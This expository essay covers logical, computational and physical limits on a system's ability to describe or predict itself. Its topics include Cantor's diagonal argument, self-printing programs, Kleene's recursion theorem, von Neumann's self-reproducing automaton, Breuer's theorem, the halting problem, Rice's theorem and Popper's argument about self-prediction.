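# Can a System Fully Describe or Predict Its Own Conduct?

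## What is self-description, and what would make it complete?

A self-description is a system's account of its own structure, state or conduct. People give one when they explain why they did something or announce what they will do next, and a computer program gives one when it logs its operations or prints its own code. Logicians have proved limits on how complete these accounts can be, philosophers have argued about whether an account of conduct can cover itself, and experimenters have measured how often people and language models describe themselves correctly. All of them have to deal with the fact that describing and predicting are things a system does. Conduct here means everything a system does, so a complete account of it would have to include the act of giving that account.

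A simple machine shows why complete self-description is difficult. It prints lines of text and must also print a record of every line it prints. If line 1 is "rain", line 2 has to be "Line 1 was: rain". Line 3 then has to record line 2, line 4 has to record line 3, and so on. After a hundred lines, the machine has recorded only ninety-nine of them. A faster machine would not catch up either, because each record is a new line that must itself be recorded.

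If the machine never stops, every line eventually gets a record. Line 100 has no record when the machine produces it, but line 101 then records it. The newest line is therefore always unrecorded, but only until the next one appears. If the machine stops, its last line stays unrecorded. Gilbert Ryle observed in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that the last entry in a diary likewise leaves its own writing unrecorded.

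The lag also depends on each record being a separate, later line. Suppose the builder drops that requirement, and the machine endlessly prints the line "This machine prints this line over and over, without end". Each line is then a true account of everything that ever appears on the paper, including itself.

That last machine describes its printing as it prints, whereas the original machine describes it afterwards. A system can also describe its conduct beforehand, which is self-prediction. Suppose a machine must announce every line it prints in a separate, earlier line. Each announcement is also a line, so it needs its own announcement. Every machine that starts printing has a first line, which no earlier line can announce, so none can obey this rule. The record-keeping rule fails only at the last line, which an endless machine does not have.

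### Kinds of completeness

A description can be complete only in relation to what it is meant to cover, so anyone who calls it complete has to specify what that is. The printed record omits the noise of the motor and the number of screws in the casing, but these omissions don't make it incomplete as a record of lines. A description of the machine's structure lists its parts and shows how they connect. A description of its present state gives, for example, the amount of paper left and the last line it printed. A description of its behaviour gives what it prints over the whole run, or what it would print under various conditions.

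The distinction between structure, state and behaviour is sharper for programs. A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. Its structure is its text, and its state at a given moment is the instruction it has reached and the contents of its memory. Its behaviour is the output, if any, it produces for each input. A function assigns an output to each input, and it is computable if some program produces the right output for every input in a finite number of steps. Different programs can compute the same function. For example, one program can double a number by multiplying it by two, and another by adding the number to itself. So a complete description of a program's behaviour does not reveal its structure.

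A complete description of a system's structure does not amount to knowledge of its behaviour. A program's text determines what it does on every input, but someone who has the text may be unable to tell what the program will do without running it. A program can even print its own text in full, as a two-line example in the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* does, but this does not enable it to predict its own behaviour. Similarly, Svozil (2016) argues in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* that a deterministic physical system that can run any program can contain a complete theory of itself, yet some of its behaviour may still be impossible to predict. Löfgren (1998), in *Phenomena of autonomy with explanations in introspective language*, restates the mathematician John von Neumann's thesis that a description of a very complicated automaton's behaviour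 is more complex than a description of its structure, while the reverse is true for a simple automaton.

A description is accurate if everything in it is true, which is a separate standard from completeness. Either standard is easy to meet alone. A machine can avoid mistakes by printing nothing about itself, or leave nothing out by printing every possible sentence about itself, including the false ones. The interesting limits concern descriptions meant to be both complete and accurate.

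### Determinism and predictability

A system's future can be determined even if the system cannot predict it. Under the usual definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the world is deterministic if its state at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterward. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) write this as U(t) = f(U(0)), where U(0) is the initial state of the universe, U(t) is its state at a later time t, and f expresses the laws.

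Predictability concerns what somebody can work out, and it is easy to confuse with determinism. In 1820, Laplace expressed determinism by imagining an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Karl Popper defined scientific determinism as the doctrine that the future state of any closed physical system can be predicted. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) treats this definition as a plain confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for finite agents inside the world, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

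Some obstacles to prediction are practical. In a chaotic system, states that begin almost alike end up far apart, so a tiny measurement error can ruin a forecast. Computing also takes time, and *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that if a computation already runs by the fastest possible method, nobody can have its result in advance. One might hope that better instruments and faster computers would keep reducing these obstacles indefinitely.

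Rummens and Cuypers describe an obstacle that would remain even if a predictor had unlimited information and computing power. Their predictor is embedded, meaning that it is part of the universe it predicts. At noon it must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to forecast the digit that a device will display at one o'clock. The device reads the slip and displays the other digit. Such a device is called a contrary agent, and any programmer could build one. The prediction cannot be correct, because it would have to match the displayed digit and the device ensures that the two differ.

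Everything in this story is determined. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution. Then it writes 0, the device displays 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can work this out at noon. The predictor still cannot make its slip correct by writing 1, because the device would then display 0.

An observer outside the universe avoids this problem because its forecast, P*, is not an event in the universe, so the device cannot react to it. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The laws and the initial state already fix both P and A. For the outside observer, the requirement P* = A just gives the value of a third unknown. For the embedded predictor, the requirement P = A is an extra constraint on two values that are already fixed, so it may or may not hold. It often does, as when an astronomer forecasts Jupiter's position, because the calculations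 have no appreciable effect on the planet's orbit. The problem arises when a prediction affects its target, which is hard to avoid when a system predicts itself.

*On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* (Wolpert, 2000) reaches a related limit for a finite universe without chaos. If the universe has room for a second copy of a computer, that computer cannot be guaranteed to predict every system correctly, because the copy is one of those systems. These limits are not evidence against determinism. *Physical unknowables*, also by Svozil, notes that a proof of unpredictability requires determinism, since the proof has to reason from the rules the system follows.

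### The diagonal argument

Each omission in the printing machine is temporary. In 1891, Cantor published his diagonal argument, which shows that an omission can remain no matter how long one waits. A diagonal argument proves that a list is incomplete by constructing an item that differs from every entry in at least one place.

Take three programs. Each accepts the number of a program as its input and prints yes or no.

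| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Program 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Program 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

The bold cells show what each program prints about itself, which is yes, no and yes. Switching each answer gives a new row of no, yes and no. This row differs from program 1's row in the first column, program 2's in the second and program 3's in the third, so it is not in the table. But it contains the correct answers to the question "Does this program print no about itself?" Therefore, none of the three programs answers that question correctly for all three.

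Three columns allow eight possible rows, so a table of three rows must lack some of them. But switching the diagonal produces a missing row for a table of any size. Adding that row as program 4 brings in a fourth column and a longer diagonal, which produces a new missing row. Even an infinite table lacks its own switched diagonal, unlike the endless printing machine, which eventually records each of its lines.

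Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, puts the argument in a general form that he takes from the mathematician F. William Lawvere. Let S be any collection whose members describe one another, and let g(a, b) be the answer that a gives about b. Let s be a switch, a rule that turns every possible answer into a different one. Now define a new row u by

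u(b) = s(g(b, b)).

Suppose some member k of the collection already gives this row, so that g(k, b) = u(b) for every b. Then it must do so when b is k itself, which means that

g(k, k) = u(k) = s(g(k, k)).

The switch would have to leave the answer g(k, k) unchanged, but by definition it changes every answer. So no member of S gives the row u.

The proof requires that the describers be among the things they describe, and that there be a switch that turns every answer into a different one. Adding a third answer such as "meaningless" does not block the proof, because a switch can turn yes into no, and both no and "meaningless" into yes. There is no switch only when there is a single possible answer. Yanofsky concludes that these are limitations, not real paradoxes, because a contradiction arises only if someone insists that the missing row is in the table.

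Suppose that every program on an endless list always prints an answer, and that a further program can look up and run any entry. Then a program can also compute the missing row by running program b on the number b and reversing what it prints. Every such list therefore omits a function that some program computes.

It is less clear that the argument depends on self-reference. Yanofsky shows that the diagonal is only the simplest path through the table, and that any path works if it takes one cell from each column and leaves out no row. In the table above, reversing program 2's answer in the first column, program 3's in the second and program 1's in the third gives yes, no, no, which is also missing from the table. He asks whether self-reference plays any real part in these theorems and leaves the question open.

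A fixed point is a value that a process returns unchanged. Squaring has fixed points at 0 and 1 and changes every other number. Swapping yes and no has no fixed point, and the diagonal argument depends on this. The theorem can also be stated in reverse. If a table contained every possible row, every rule for changing answers would have a fixed point.

For predictions, a fixed point is a prediction that remains true after it has had its effect. Rummens and Cuypers illustrate this by replacing the contrary device with a compliant one, which displays whatever digit is on the slip. The equation is now P = P, and both 0 and 1 solve it. They regard solvable cases like this as exceptional, which seems too pessimistic for a choice between two digits. The device can copy the slip, reverse it, always display 0 or always display 1, and only reversal lacks a fixed point. This count doesn't show how often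 each kind of device occurs in practice, but the contrary one looks more like the exception.

### Two views of the relation between account and conduct

On the hierarchical view, an account of conduct belongs to a higher level than the conduct. The account cannot cover itself, but a further account can cover it. Ryle held this view of people's comments on their own actions. Logicians similarly describe one language, the object language, in another, the metalanguage. In the printing machine, line 3 would be on a higher level than line 2, and line 4 on a higher level than line 3.

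On the complementary view, a system needs both a description and a process that carries it out, and neither can fully express the other. Löfgren holds this view of language, where the process is interpretation. *From Complementarity to Bootstrapping of Distinctions* illustrates interpretation with the development of an organism from its genes. In the printing machine, the description would be the lines on the paper, and the process would be carried out by the mechanism that reads and prints them.

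## Can a system contain, or find out, a complete description of itself?

The philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a map of England drawn on a levelled patch of English ground. In the *Supplementary Essay* in the Gifford Archives, he requires the map to be perfect, with a counterpart for every detail on the surface of England. Because the map is one of those details, it must include a picture of itself, which must include a smaller picture of itself, and so on without end. If the series stopped at a map with no further map inside it, the original map would not be perfect.

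On real ground the map-maker would soon run out of room. England is roughly 600 kilometres from north to south, so at a scale of 1 to 1,000 the first map would be 600 metres long, the second 60 centimetres and the third 0.6 millimetres. The fifth would be a few atoms long, and the sixth would be smaller than an atom. If space were endlessly divisible, the maps would converge on a single point, as Royce observes. That point lies on the place it represents, which makes it a fixed point of the mapping.

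Royce did not think the endless series made the map absurd. If a part of England perfectly mapped the whole, all the maps would exist at once, and nobody would have to finish drawing them. He connected this with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection as one whose members pair off one to one with the members of only a part of it. The whole numbers meet this definition because doubling pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, which makes the even numbers a perfect map of all the whole numbers.

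Dedekind's own example was his realm of thoughts. He paired each thought s with the further thought that s can be an object of his thinking, which maps the whole realm into a part of itself. Royce concluded that a self, if it is anything final, has this structure when completely expressed, but he denied that anyone's mental life has it from one instant to the next.

No finite system can meet Dedekind's definition. A system with ten parts would need a map with ten parts, one for each. But the map is only a portion of the system, so it has at most nine.

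This count assumes that each part of the system has its own part of the description. Maps of Royce's kind work that way, but a sentence can describe many parts at once. "A hundred rows of a hundred tiles" describes ten thousand tiles in seven words. Calude, Campbell and colleagues, in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, accept that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part. But they take a description to be an algorithmic representation, a set of instructions that would allow the system to simulate itself. Such instructions can be much shorter than a list of everything they produce.

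Brevity alone does not solve Royce's problem. Ten thousand tiles in random colours would require a long list of colours. And if someone carved the short sentence describing the regular tiles into one of them, a complete description of that floor would also have to cover the carving. A description inside the system it describes therefore needs some way to cover itself without containing a second copy of itself.

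### Programs that print themselves

Suppose a machine obeys written instructions, and the instruction *Print "rain"* makes it print the word "rain". No instruction of this form can make the machine print the instruction itself, because the instruction always contains the word "Print" and a pair of quotation marks in addition to the text it prints, so it is always longer than its output. Putting the whole instruction inside another pair of quotation marks, after another "Print", only makes the machine print the old instruction, which is shorter than the new one.

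The solution is to use the stored text twice:

> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks."

The second half of this instruction is a text in quotation marks, and the first half tells the machine what to do with that text. The machine prints the text first without quotation marks, which reproduces the first half, and then with them, which reproduces the second. The output matches the instruction letter for letter.

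The stored text is a copy of only the first half. The machine can produce the second half by putting quotation marks around that text, so it doesn't need to store the second half too. This avoids an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions.

The same method works in a real programming language. In Python, this program prints itself:

```
s = 's = {!r}\nprint(s.format(s))'
print(s.format(s))
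```

The first line stores a text under the name `s`, in which `{!r}` marks a gap and `\n` marks a line break. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the text and prints the result. Programmers call such programs quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Yanofsky discusses Quine's phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation", which becomes a paradoxical sentence about itself when it follows its own quotation. The paradox comes from the word "falsehood". A self-printing program uses its text twice in the same way, but without paradox.

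### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that guarantees self-printing programs in every general-purpose programming language. Number all the programs in the language, and write φₙ for the function that program n computes. Let h be any computable rule that turns each program's number into a program's number. The recursion theorem states that, for some n,

φₙ = φ_h(n).

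In other words, any rule for rewriting programs leaves at least one program with the same output for each input, even if the rule changes that program's text.

Yanofsky's proof has three steps:

1. For each number m, write a new program that takes an input x and runs program m on the number m. If this produces a number k, the new program then runs program h(k) on x. Call the new program's number s(m).
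2. Writing the new program is a mechanical job that does not involve running it. Some program t can therefore do the job, returning s(m) when given m.
3. Give program t its own number, and let n be the result, s(t). By step 1, program n begins by running program t on the number t, which produces n. It then runs program h(n) on x. Programs n and h(n) therefore do the same thing with every input.

The third step uses t both as a program and as the number the program runs on. The self-printing instruction similarly uses its stored text once as an instruction and once as a quotation.

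The theorem yields a self-printing program when h is chosen so that program h(y) ignores its input and prints the number y. The theorem supplies an n for which program n does what program h(n) does, which is to print n. Since n encodes the program's text, the program has printed a complete description of its own structure. Other choices of h yield programs that do something else with their own text, such as count its letters.

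The recursion theorem is compatible with the diagonal argument, even though that argument relies on a switch that has no fixed point. The theorem allows for programs that run forever, whereas every entry in the diagonal argument's table was a definite answer. Suppose h rewrites every program so that the program adds 1 to its answer. No number equals itself plus 1, yet by the theorem some program behaves the same after the rewriting. That program never finishes running, so it has no answer to add 1 to.

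Svozil uses this construction to argue that a physical system can contain a complete theory of itself, which here is the number n. The claim is correct for the program but less convincing for the physical system, because n does not describe the hardware. A brass computer and a silicon one could run the same program and print the same number. A description that also covered the machine would need enough information for someone to build it.

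### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published in 1966 after his death, von Neumann designed a machine that contains a description of this kind and uses it to build a copy of itself. A constructor builds whatever machine a description specifies, a copier duplicates a description without carrying it out, and a controller operates the other two in turn. Let D be the machine that these three components form, and d(D) a description of D, stored on a tape attached to it.

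The controller first passes d(D) to the constructor, which follows the description to build a second D without a tape. The controller then passes d(D) to the copier, which makes a second tape, and the controller attaches this tape to the new machine. The result is another D with its own d(D), identical to the original.

The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but it does not describe itself. If it did, it would have to contain a description of that description, and Royce's regress would return. Copying avoids this because a copier can duplicate a tape without a description of what is on it. A machine with only the constructor would build offspring that had no tape and so could not reproduce. Calude and colleagues treat this kind of self-reproduction as one application of Kleene's theorem. The physicist Howard Pattee later used the tape's double role to support a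 version of the complementary view.

In one version of the design, the machine is a pattern on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. The tape specifies the initial state of every square in D, so it completely describes D's initial structure. As soon as D starts to work, some of those squares change, and the tape no longer describes D's present state.

### A machine that cannot recover its starting state

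Von Neumann's machine has a description of itself because a designer wrote the tape. A system might instead try to obtain such a description by examining itself, and a simple machine shows why this can be difficult. The machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. It has a lamp and two buttons, which work as follows.

| State before pressing | Button a | Button b | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp lights | lamp stays dark | 2 |
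| 2 | lamp stays dark | lamp stays dark | 2 |
| 3 | lamp stays dark | lamp lights | 2 |

An experimenter who knows this table wants to find out which state the machine is in. If she presses a and the lamp lights, the state was 1. If the lamp stays dark, the state was 2 or 3, and she can no longer find out which, because the machine is now in state 2 either way. If she presses b first, she can identify state 3 but cannot tell 1 from 2. So no sequence of presses always reveals the starting state. If the three states are equally likely, one press raises her chance of naming the right state from one in three to two in three, and further presses don't improve it.

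For any two of the states, some experiment can tell them apart. Button a separates 1 from 2, button b separates 2 from 3, and either button separates 1 from 3. But each test destroys the information required for the other. If the experimenter had two machines in the same state, she could press a on one and b on the other and always learn which state they had been in. With one machine, she always knows its state after a press, because every press leaves it in state 2, but she may no longer be able to find out which state it was in before.

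The idea comes from Edward F. Moore's *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), where the experimenter is outside the machine. Svozil applies it to self-inspection. If one part of a system must press buttons on another to learn the other's state, it faces the same choice between a and b as an outside experimenter.

Svozil also gives a general argument that self-inspection has limits. He assumes that measuring a system disturbs it and represents the disturbance as a rule that turns every outcome into a different one. He uses this rule to change the outcomes in a diagonal argument, which yields a measurement that the system cannot perform on itself.

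Svozil assumes that the disturbance has no fixed point, meaning that it changes every state. This is stronger than the ordinary observation that measurements disturb things, and it doesn't capture whether a disturbance destroys information, which depends on whether it merges states. In the three-state machine, neither button changes state 2, so the disturbance has a fixed point, but the experimenter still loses information because the buttons merge three states into one. A measurement that swapped the states of a two-state machine would have no fixed point, but anyone who knew about the swap could correct for it.

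He accepts that in classical physics the disturbance can in principle be as small as one likes. In his example of two coupled pendulums, a very light one measures a very heavy one and hardly affects its swing. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum, because the two parts must exchange at least one quantum.

### Breuer's theorem

Adding a gauge that shows its state could make the three-state machine easier to inspect, but better instruments cannot remove every limit on self-measurement. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) shows that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This applies to classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or at random.

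The argument has two assumptions. The first is that anything the observer learns must make a difference to the observer's state, as a thermometer's reading depends on the height of its mercury. The second is that the observer is a proper part of the system, so something else in the system can vary while the observer's state stays the same.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) states the theorem as follows. Let w be a state of the whole system, and let R(w) be the observer's state when the whole is in w. If two states w and w′ have R(w) = R(w′), the observer cannot tell them apart, and every nontrivial system of this kind has at least one such pair. In the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole.

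A system of three switches illustrates this. Each switch is up or down, so the system has eight states. The observer consists of the first two switches and has four states. Suppose it measures the third switch by copying its position to the second. If the copying works, the second switch matches the third. But the system also has states in which the two differ, perhaps because the copying failed. The observer is then in the same state as if it had correctly measured a third switch in the opposite position.

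Breuer's theorem rules out a method that works in every state, but it allows the observer to be right in some. Suppose that each of the observer's four states stands for an exact description of all three switches. The observer can then give only four different descriptions, so it can correctly describe at most four of the system's eight states. If the system is in one of those states, the observer has a complete and accurate description of the present state of a system that contains it.

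This is why the theorem is compatible with self-printing programs and von Neumann's machine. A program's text stays the same while the program runs, and von Neumann's tape describes one initial arrangement. Neither has to track every state the system might enter.

A better monitor does not help. If the builder adds a fourth switch to record the position of the third, the observer has three switches and eight states, but the whole has four switches and sixteen states, still two for every state of the observer. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) uses a generic model of physical interaction to prove a theorem that severely restricts self-observation, self-representation and self-control. The paper applies the theorem to systems in which a meta-level component observes or controls the rest, and argues that adding capabilities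 to that component cannot overcome the restriction.

In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts argues that no observer can perfectly observe even its own state. This matters for Breuer's theorem because one might try to avoid the theorem by making the observer the whole system, so that nothing outside it could vary. In Aerts's model, the observer's initial state determines which yes-or-no test it performs, and its final state records the answer. An observation is perfect only if it would give the right answer for every state the observed system could be in. Aerts also requires that the observer be able to perform any such test with yes and no exchanged.

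When a system observes itself, the states that perform the tests are also the states being tested. They therefore label both the rows and the columns of a table of answers, as the programs did in the diagonal argument, and reversing the answers on the diagonal gives a property that no state of the observer tests correctly. Aerts's result rules out only perfect self-observation. An observer may still correctly test many of its own properties, and a second observer may be able to test the one that the first cannot.

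In quantum mechanics, two systems can be correlated in ways that neither system's own state reveals. Breuer also concludes that an observer cannot measure such correlations between itself and an outside system. He further claims that an observer inside a system cannot distinguish a pure quantum state from a statistical mixture of states by studying many cases. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes this last claim, though it accepts the theorem for both classical and quantum measurements.

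### Descriptions given and descriptions found

According to Calude and colleagues, von Neumann realised that a system's "passive" description of itself must differ from an "active" one. An outside agent supplies a passive description, which a finite system can store and use to simulate itself. A system obtains an active description by inspecting itself, which Calude and colleagues say is impossible in general. Svozil likewise says that how a system could obtain its complete theory is "an altogether different issue" from whether it can contain one.

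Besides interference between tests, as in the three-state machine, both works cite the rule inference problem, which is the problem of working out a system's program from a record of its behaviour. Suppose a system has received the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and answered 2, 4, 6 and 8. It may double every input, or it may double every number up to a million and answer 0 after that. Further observations eliminate some candidates but always leave others, and no general procedure identifies the right rule in every case.

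These results do not rule out self-inspection in every system. An ordinary computer can read its own program from memory, character by character, without changing it. This gives the computer a complete description of the program's structure without inferring anything from behaviour. It works because the memory stores the program in a stable form and engineers have given the computer a reliable way to read it. The three-state machine has no such facility, and its buttons change the state they test.

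A system that relies on a description from outside has a different weakness, since the description may be wrong. Suppose someone miscopies the self-printing instruction, writing "three times" instead of "twice" in the stored text but leaving the first half unchanged. The machine still prints the stored text twice, as the first half instructs. Both halves of its output now say "three times", so the output is not an accurate copy of the instruction that produced it. The machine does not detect the error, because no step in its procedure compares the output with the instruction.

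## Can a system work out what it will do before it does it?

A program may have its own full text and still be unable to predict its output. Two short programs fare very differently at self-prediction.

One prints "I will print 1" and then prints 1. Its announcement is correct, and no calculation went into it, because the programmer simply wrote an announcement and an action that match. The other program contains a predictor, a program that takes any program's text and forecasts the first digit it will print:

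```
forecast = predict(my_own_text)
if forecast == 1: print(0)
else: print(1)
```

By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text and run any given prediction program on it. A contrary program does this, then prints 0 if the predictor forecasts 1, and prints 1 if the predictor forecasts anything else. If the predictor never produces a forecast, the contrary program prints nothing, but the predictor has still failed. The argument assumes nothing about how the predictor works, so no program can correctly predict every program.

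Nobody has to show the contrary program a forecast, because it runs the predictor itself. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, reports that the philosopher Victor Gijsbers concludes from this that even a predictor outside the universe would fail if something inside the universe could run the same method. That seems right about the method, but an observer could use a different one. Suppose the built-in predictor always forecasts 1. Anyone who reads the code can see that its contrary program will print 0, and a predictor that always forecasts 0 gets this program right. The second predictor fails on its own contrary program, which prints 1. For any program, some predictor gives the right forecast, even though every predictor fails on at least one program.

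### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single program that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether that program finishes on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

The proof adapts the contrary program. If a halting predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would loop forever if predicted to finish, and stop at once if predicted to run forever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases. Yanofsky treats this as an instance of his general diagonal theorem.

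If a program eventually stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop. While it is still running, though, an observer may not be able to tell whether it ever will. For example, a program could check the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would run forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is such a sum, is true. After the program has checked a billion numbers without stopping, an observer knows only that those billion are sums of two primes. A halting predictor would settle the conjecture by determining whether the program ever stops.

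### What the theorem leaves open

The halting theorem rules out a single method that works for every program and input, so it does not show that any particular program's behaviour is unknowable. For one program and one input, some program always correctly answers whether the first one finishes, because either a program that just prints "finishes" is right or one that just prints "runs forever" is.

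Complete prediction is possible for some restricted classes of programs. A program that receives no input and has ten bits of memory, including its record of which instruction comes next, can be in only 1,024 states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it has been in some state twice and will loop forever. A predictor can therefore determine whether the program will halt by running it for 1,024 steps. But the predictor has to store the ten bits and also count the steps, so it needs more memory than the program it predicts and cannot be that program. The method is also useless for an ordinary computer, since one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion states.

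Another restricted class consists of programs in which the number of times each loop runs is fixed before the loop begins. These programs always finish, but the diagonal argument shows that they cannot compute some functions that other always-finishing programs can. Löfgren describes a language designer's choice between two kinds of language. In an ordinary programming language, a mechanical check can tell whether a text is a proper program, but the programs do not in general describe which inputs they finish on. If the designer instead admits all and only the programs that finish on every input, no mechanical check can identify them.

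A predictor may also abstain. If it prints "don't know" about its contrary program and any other program it cannot settle, every forecast it does give can be right. The theorem rules out only a predictor that always gives a forecast and is never wrong.

Tossing coins gives a predictor at best an even chance of being right about its contrary program. Suppose the predictor tosses three coins and lets the result influence its forecast. The contrary program can run the predictor on all eight possible results, count how often it forecasts each digit, and print the one it forecasts less often.

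No method can decide whether every program will halt, but a method can decide it for most programs of a certain kind. *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) gives such a method for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. When the tape has an end on one side, the method works for a share of machines that approaches 100 per cent as the machines get larger. This is because most randomly chosen machines soon run off the end of the tape. The result is therefore much less useful for the programs people write, which are not random.

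### Rice's theorem

No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish. The same is true of predictions that seem more modest, such as whether a program doubles every number. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that this limit applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning its output for each input.

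An example with doubling shows how the proof works. Suppose a program could always determine whether another program doubles every number. To find out whether program p finishes on input x, someone could write a new program q that takes a number y, runs p on x, ignores the result and then prints 2y. This program doubles every number if p finishes on x, and prints nothing if p runs forever. Testing whether q doubles every number would therefore solve the halting problem for p on x.

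The same construction works for any other behaviour that a program running forever lacks. If a program running forever has the behaviour, the proof uses the absence of that behaviour instead, since a test for one is also a test for the other.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the letter k, or of its speed, such as whether it finishes within a hundred steps on input 5. Two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, and an observer can answer the hundred-step question by running the program for a hundred steps. The theorem also does not rule out proofs about individual programs. A programmer who has proved that a program multiplies its input by two can have it truthfully print "I double every number" before it calculates the result.

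### Von Neumann's complexity thesis

Von Neumann proposed that the behaviour of a simple automaton is easier to describe than its structure, but that the reverse is true of very complicated automata. Rice's theorem helps explain this thesis.

A doorbell is an example of the simple case. "It rings while someone presses the button" describes its behaviour, but a description of its structure has to cover the battery, the coil, the hammer and the wiring.

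One objection to the other half of the thesis is that a program's text determines its output. The phrase "whatever this program prints", followed by the text, therefore describes the program's behaviour, and it is only a few words longer than a description of the structure. If the complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it, behaviour can never be much more complex than structure. The thesis needs a stricter standard for descriptions, such as requiring that someone can read off what the machine will do without waiting for the machine to do it.

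Löfgren supports the thesis with the difference between listing and deciding. A program can run every other program a few steps at a time, returning to each repeatedly, and print a program's number when that program finishes. Its text is short, but a description of its behaviour that met the stricter standard would have to state, for every number, whether the program will ever print it. That would solve the halting problem, so no program, however long, can provide such a description.

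This example supports the thesis only if "very complicated" doesn't mean having many parts. The listing program would fit on a page, whereas an airliner has millions of parts. The program's behaviour is hard to describe because it can run every other program, and a machine needs surprisingly few parts to do that.

### Why self-simulation finishes too late

The halting problem does not prevent prediction over a fixed number of steps, because running a program for 2,000 steps always shows what it will have printed by then. But a system predicting its own conduct needs the answer before it reaches that step.

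Suppose a program must output at step 1,000 what it will do at step 2,000, and it computes this by simulating itself. Simulating one step takes at least one step, so if the program spends ten steps preparing, the simulated copy stays at least ten steps behind. At step 1,000, the copy has reached step 990 at best. It reaches step 2,000 at the program's step 2,010 at the earliest, so this simulation can't produce the prediction before the program acts.

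If the program has to simulate itself right up to its own announcement, it never announces anything. Let T be the number of steps it takes to reach the announcement, a the steps it spends preparing, and c the steps it spends imitating each step of its copy. Then

T = a + cT.

If c is 1, a would have to be 0, and if c is more than 1, T would have to be negative, so the equation has a suitable solution only if c is less than 1. With a = 10 and c = ½, for example, T = 20. But a simulation that takes half a step per simulated step is not going through the copy's steps one by one, so it must be using a shortcut.

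The results of many programs can be calculated in fewer steps than the programs take. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time performs 999 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total, 500,500, with one addition, one multiplication and one division. Self-prediction can also be quick when later conduct does not depend on most of the earlier steps. If a program sounds a bell at step 2,000 whatever it has calculated by then, it can predict this by reading that instruction.

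A predictor that is right about every program must take almost as long as some of those programs take to run. Suppose a predictor could take any program and any deadline T and forecast what the program will have printed by step T, using at most nine-tenths of T steps. A program can be written to run this predictor on itself with a deadline of a million steps and then print the opposite of the forecast. The forecast is ready by step 900,000, which leaves 100,000 steps to contradict it. The program also needs time to obtain its own text and reverse the forecast, but that time does not grow in proportion to the deadline, so with a sufficiently distant deadline the program can finish in time and make the forecast wrong.

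Calude and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They suppose that a universal computer, one that can run any program, could reproduce the result of every computation in less time than the computation took. The computer could then produce any output faster than its own fastest way of producing it, which is a contradiction. They conclude that every universal predictor is "too slow" for certain tasks. The proof is very general, but it refutes only a predictor that is faster than every computation, not one that is faster than all but the most efficient computations.

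How long a program runs may also bear little relation to its length. Calude and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number that a program of length n or less can print. This function eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute. If a program of length n has not finished after roughly as many steps as the function's value at n, it never will, and some programs of about that length take roughly that many steps to finish. Anyone who could compute the function would know how long to wait and could solve the halting problem.

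A better-known version counts the steps of Turing machines that use two symbols and start with a blank tape. Among machines with four internal states, the longest run that halts takes 107 steps. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved that the maximum for five states is 47,176,870. The instruction table of the machine that reaches this maximum has only ten entries.

Physics also limits how fast a system can compute. Calude and colleagues cite a result by Daniele Mundici that a computation of n steps using energy E takes a time of at least n²h/2πE, where h is Planck's constant. Doubling the number of steps therefore quadruples the minimum time for the same energy. With one joule, 10³⁰ steps would take more than a hundred million times the present age of the universe. More energy reduces the minimum time, so the limit for a given machine depends on how much energy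 it can use.

Calude and colleagues also think their argument justifies Gödel's remark that a complete theory of a person's behaviour may exist although no mischievous person will ever learn it. Their proof shows less than this, because a person could learn the theory and still be too slow to work out from it what they will do tomorrow.

### Popper's argument about up-to-date information

In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot completely predict its own future, even under classical physics. His predictor knows all the physical laws and can do every relevant calculation, according to Takács, but it is part of the system it has to predict.

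To predict its own future, such a machine needs information about its present state. Storing this information changes the machine's memory, so the stored record describes its earlier state. The machine can correct the record, but that changes its memory again. By this argument, the machine's information about itself can never be both complete and up to date.

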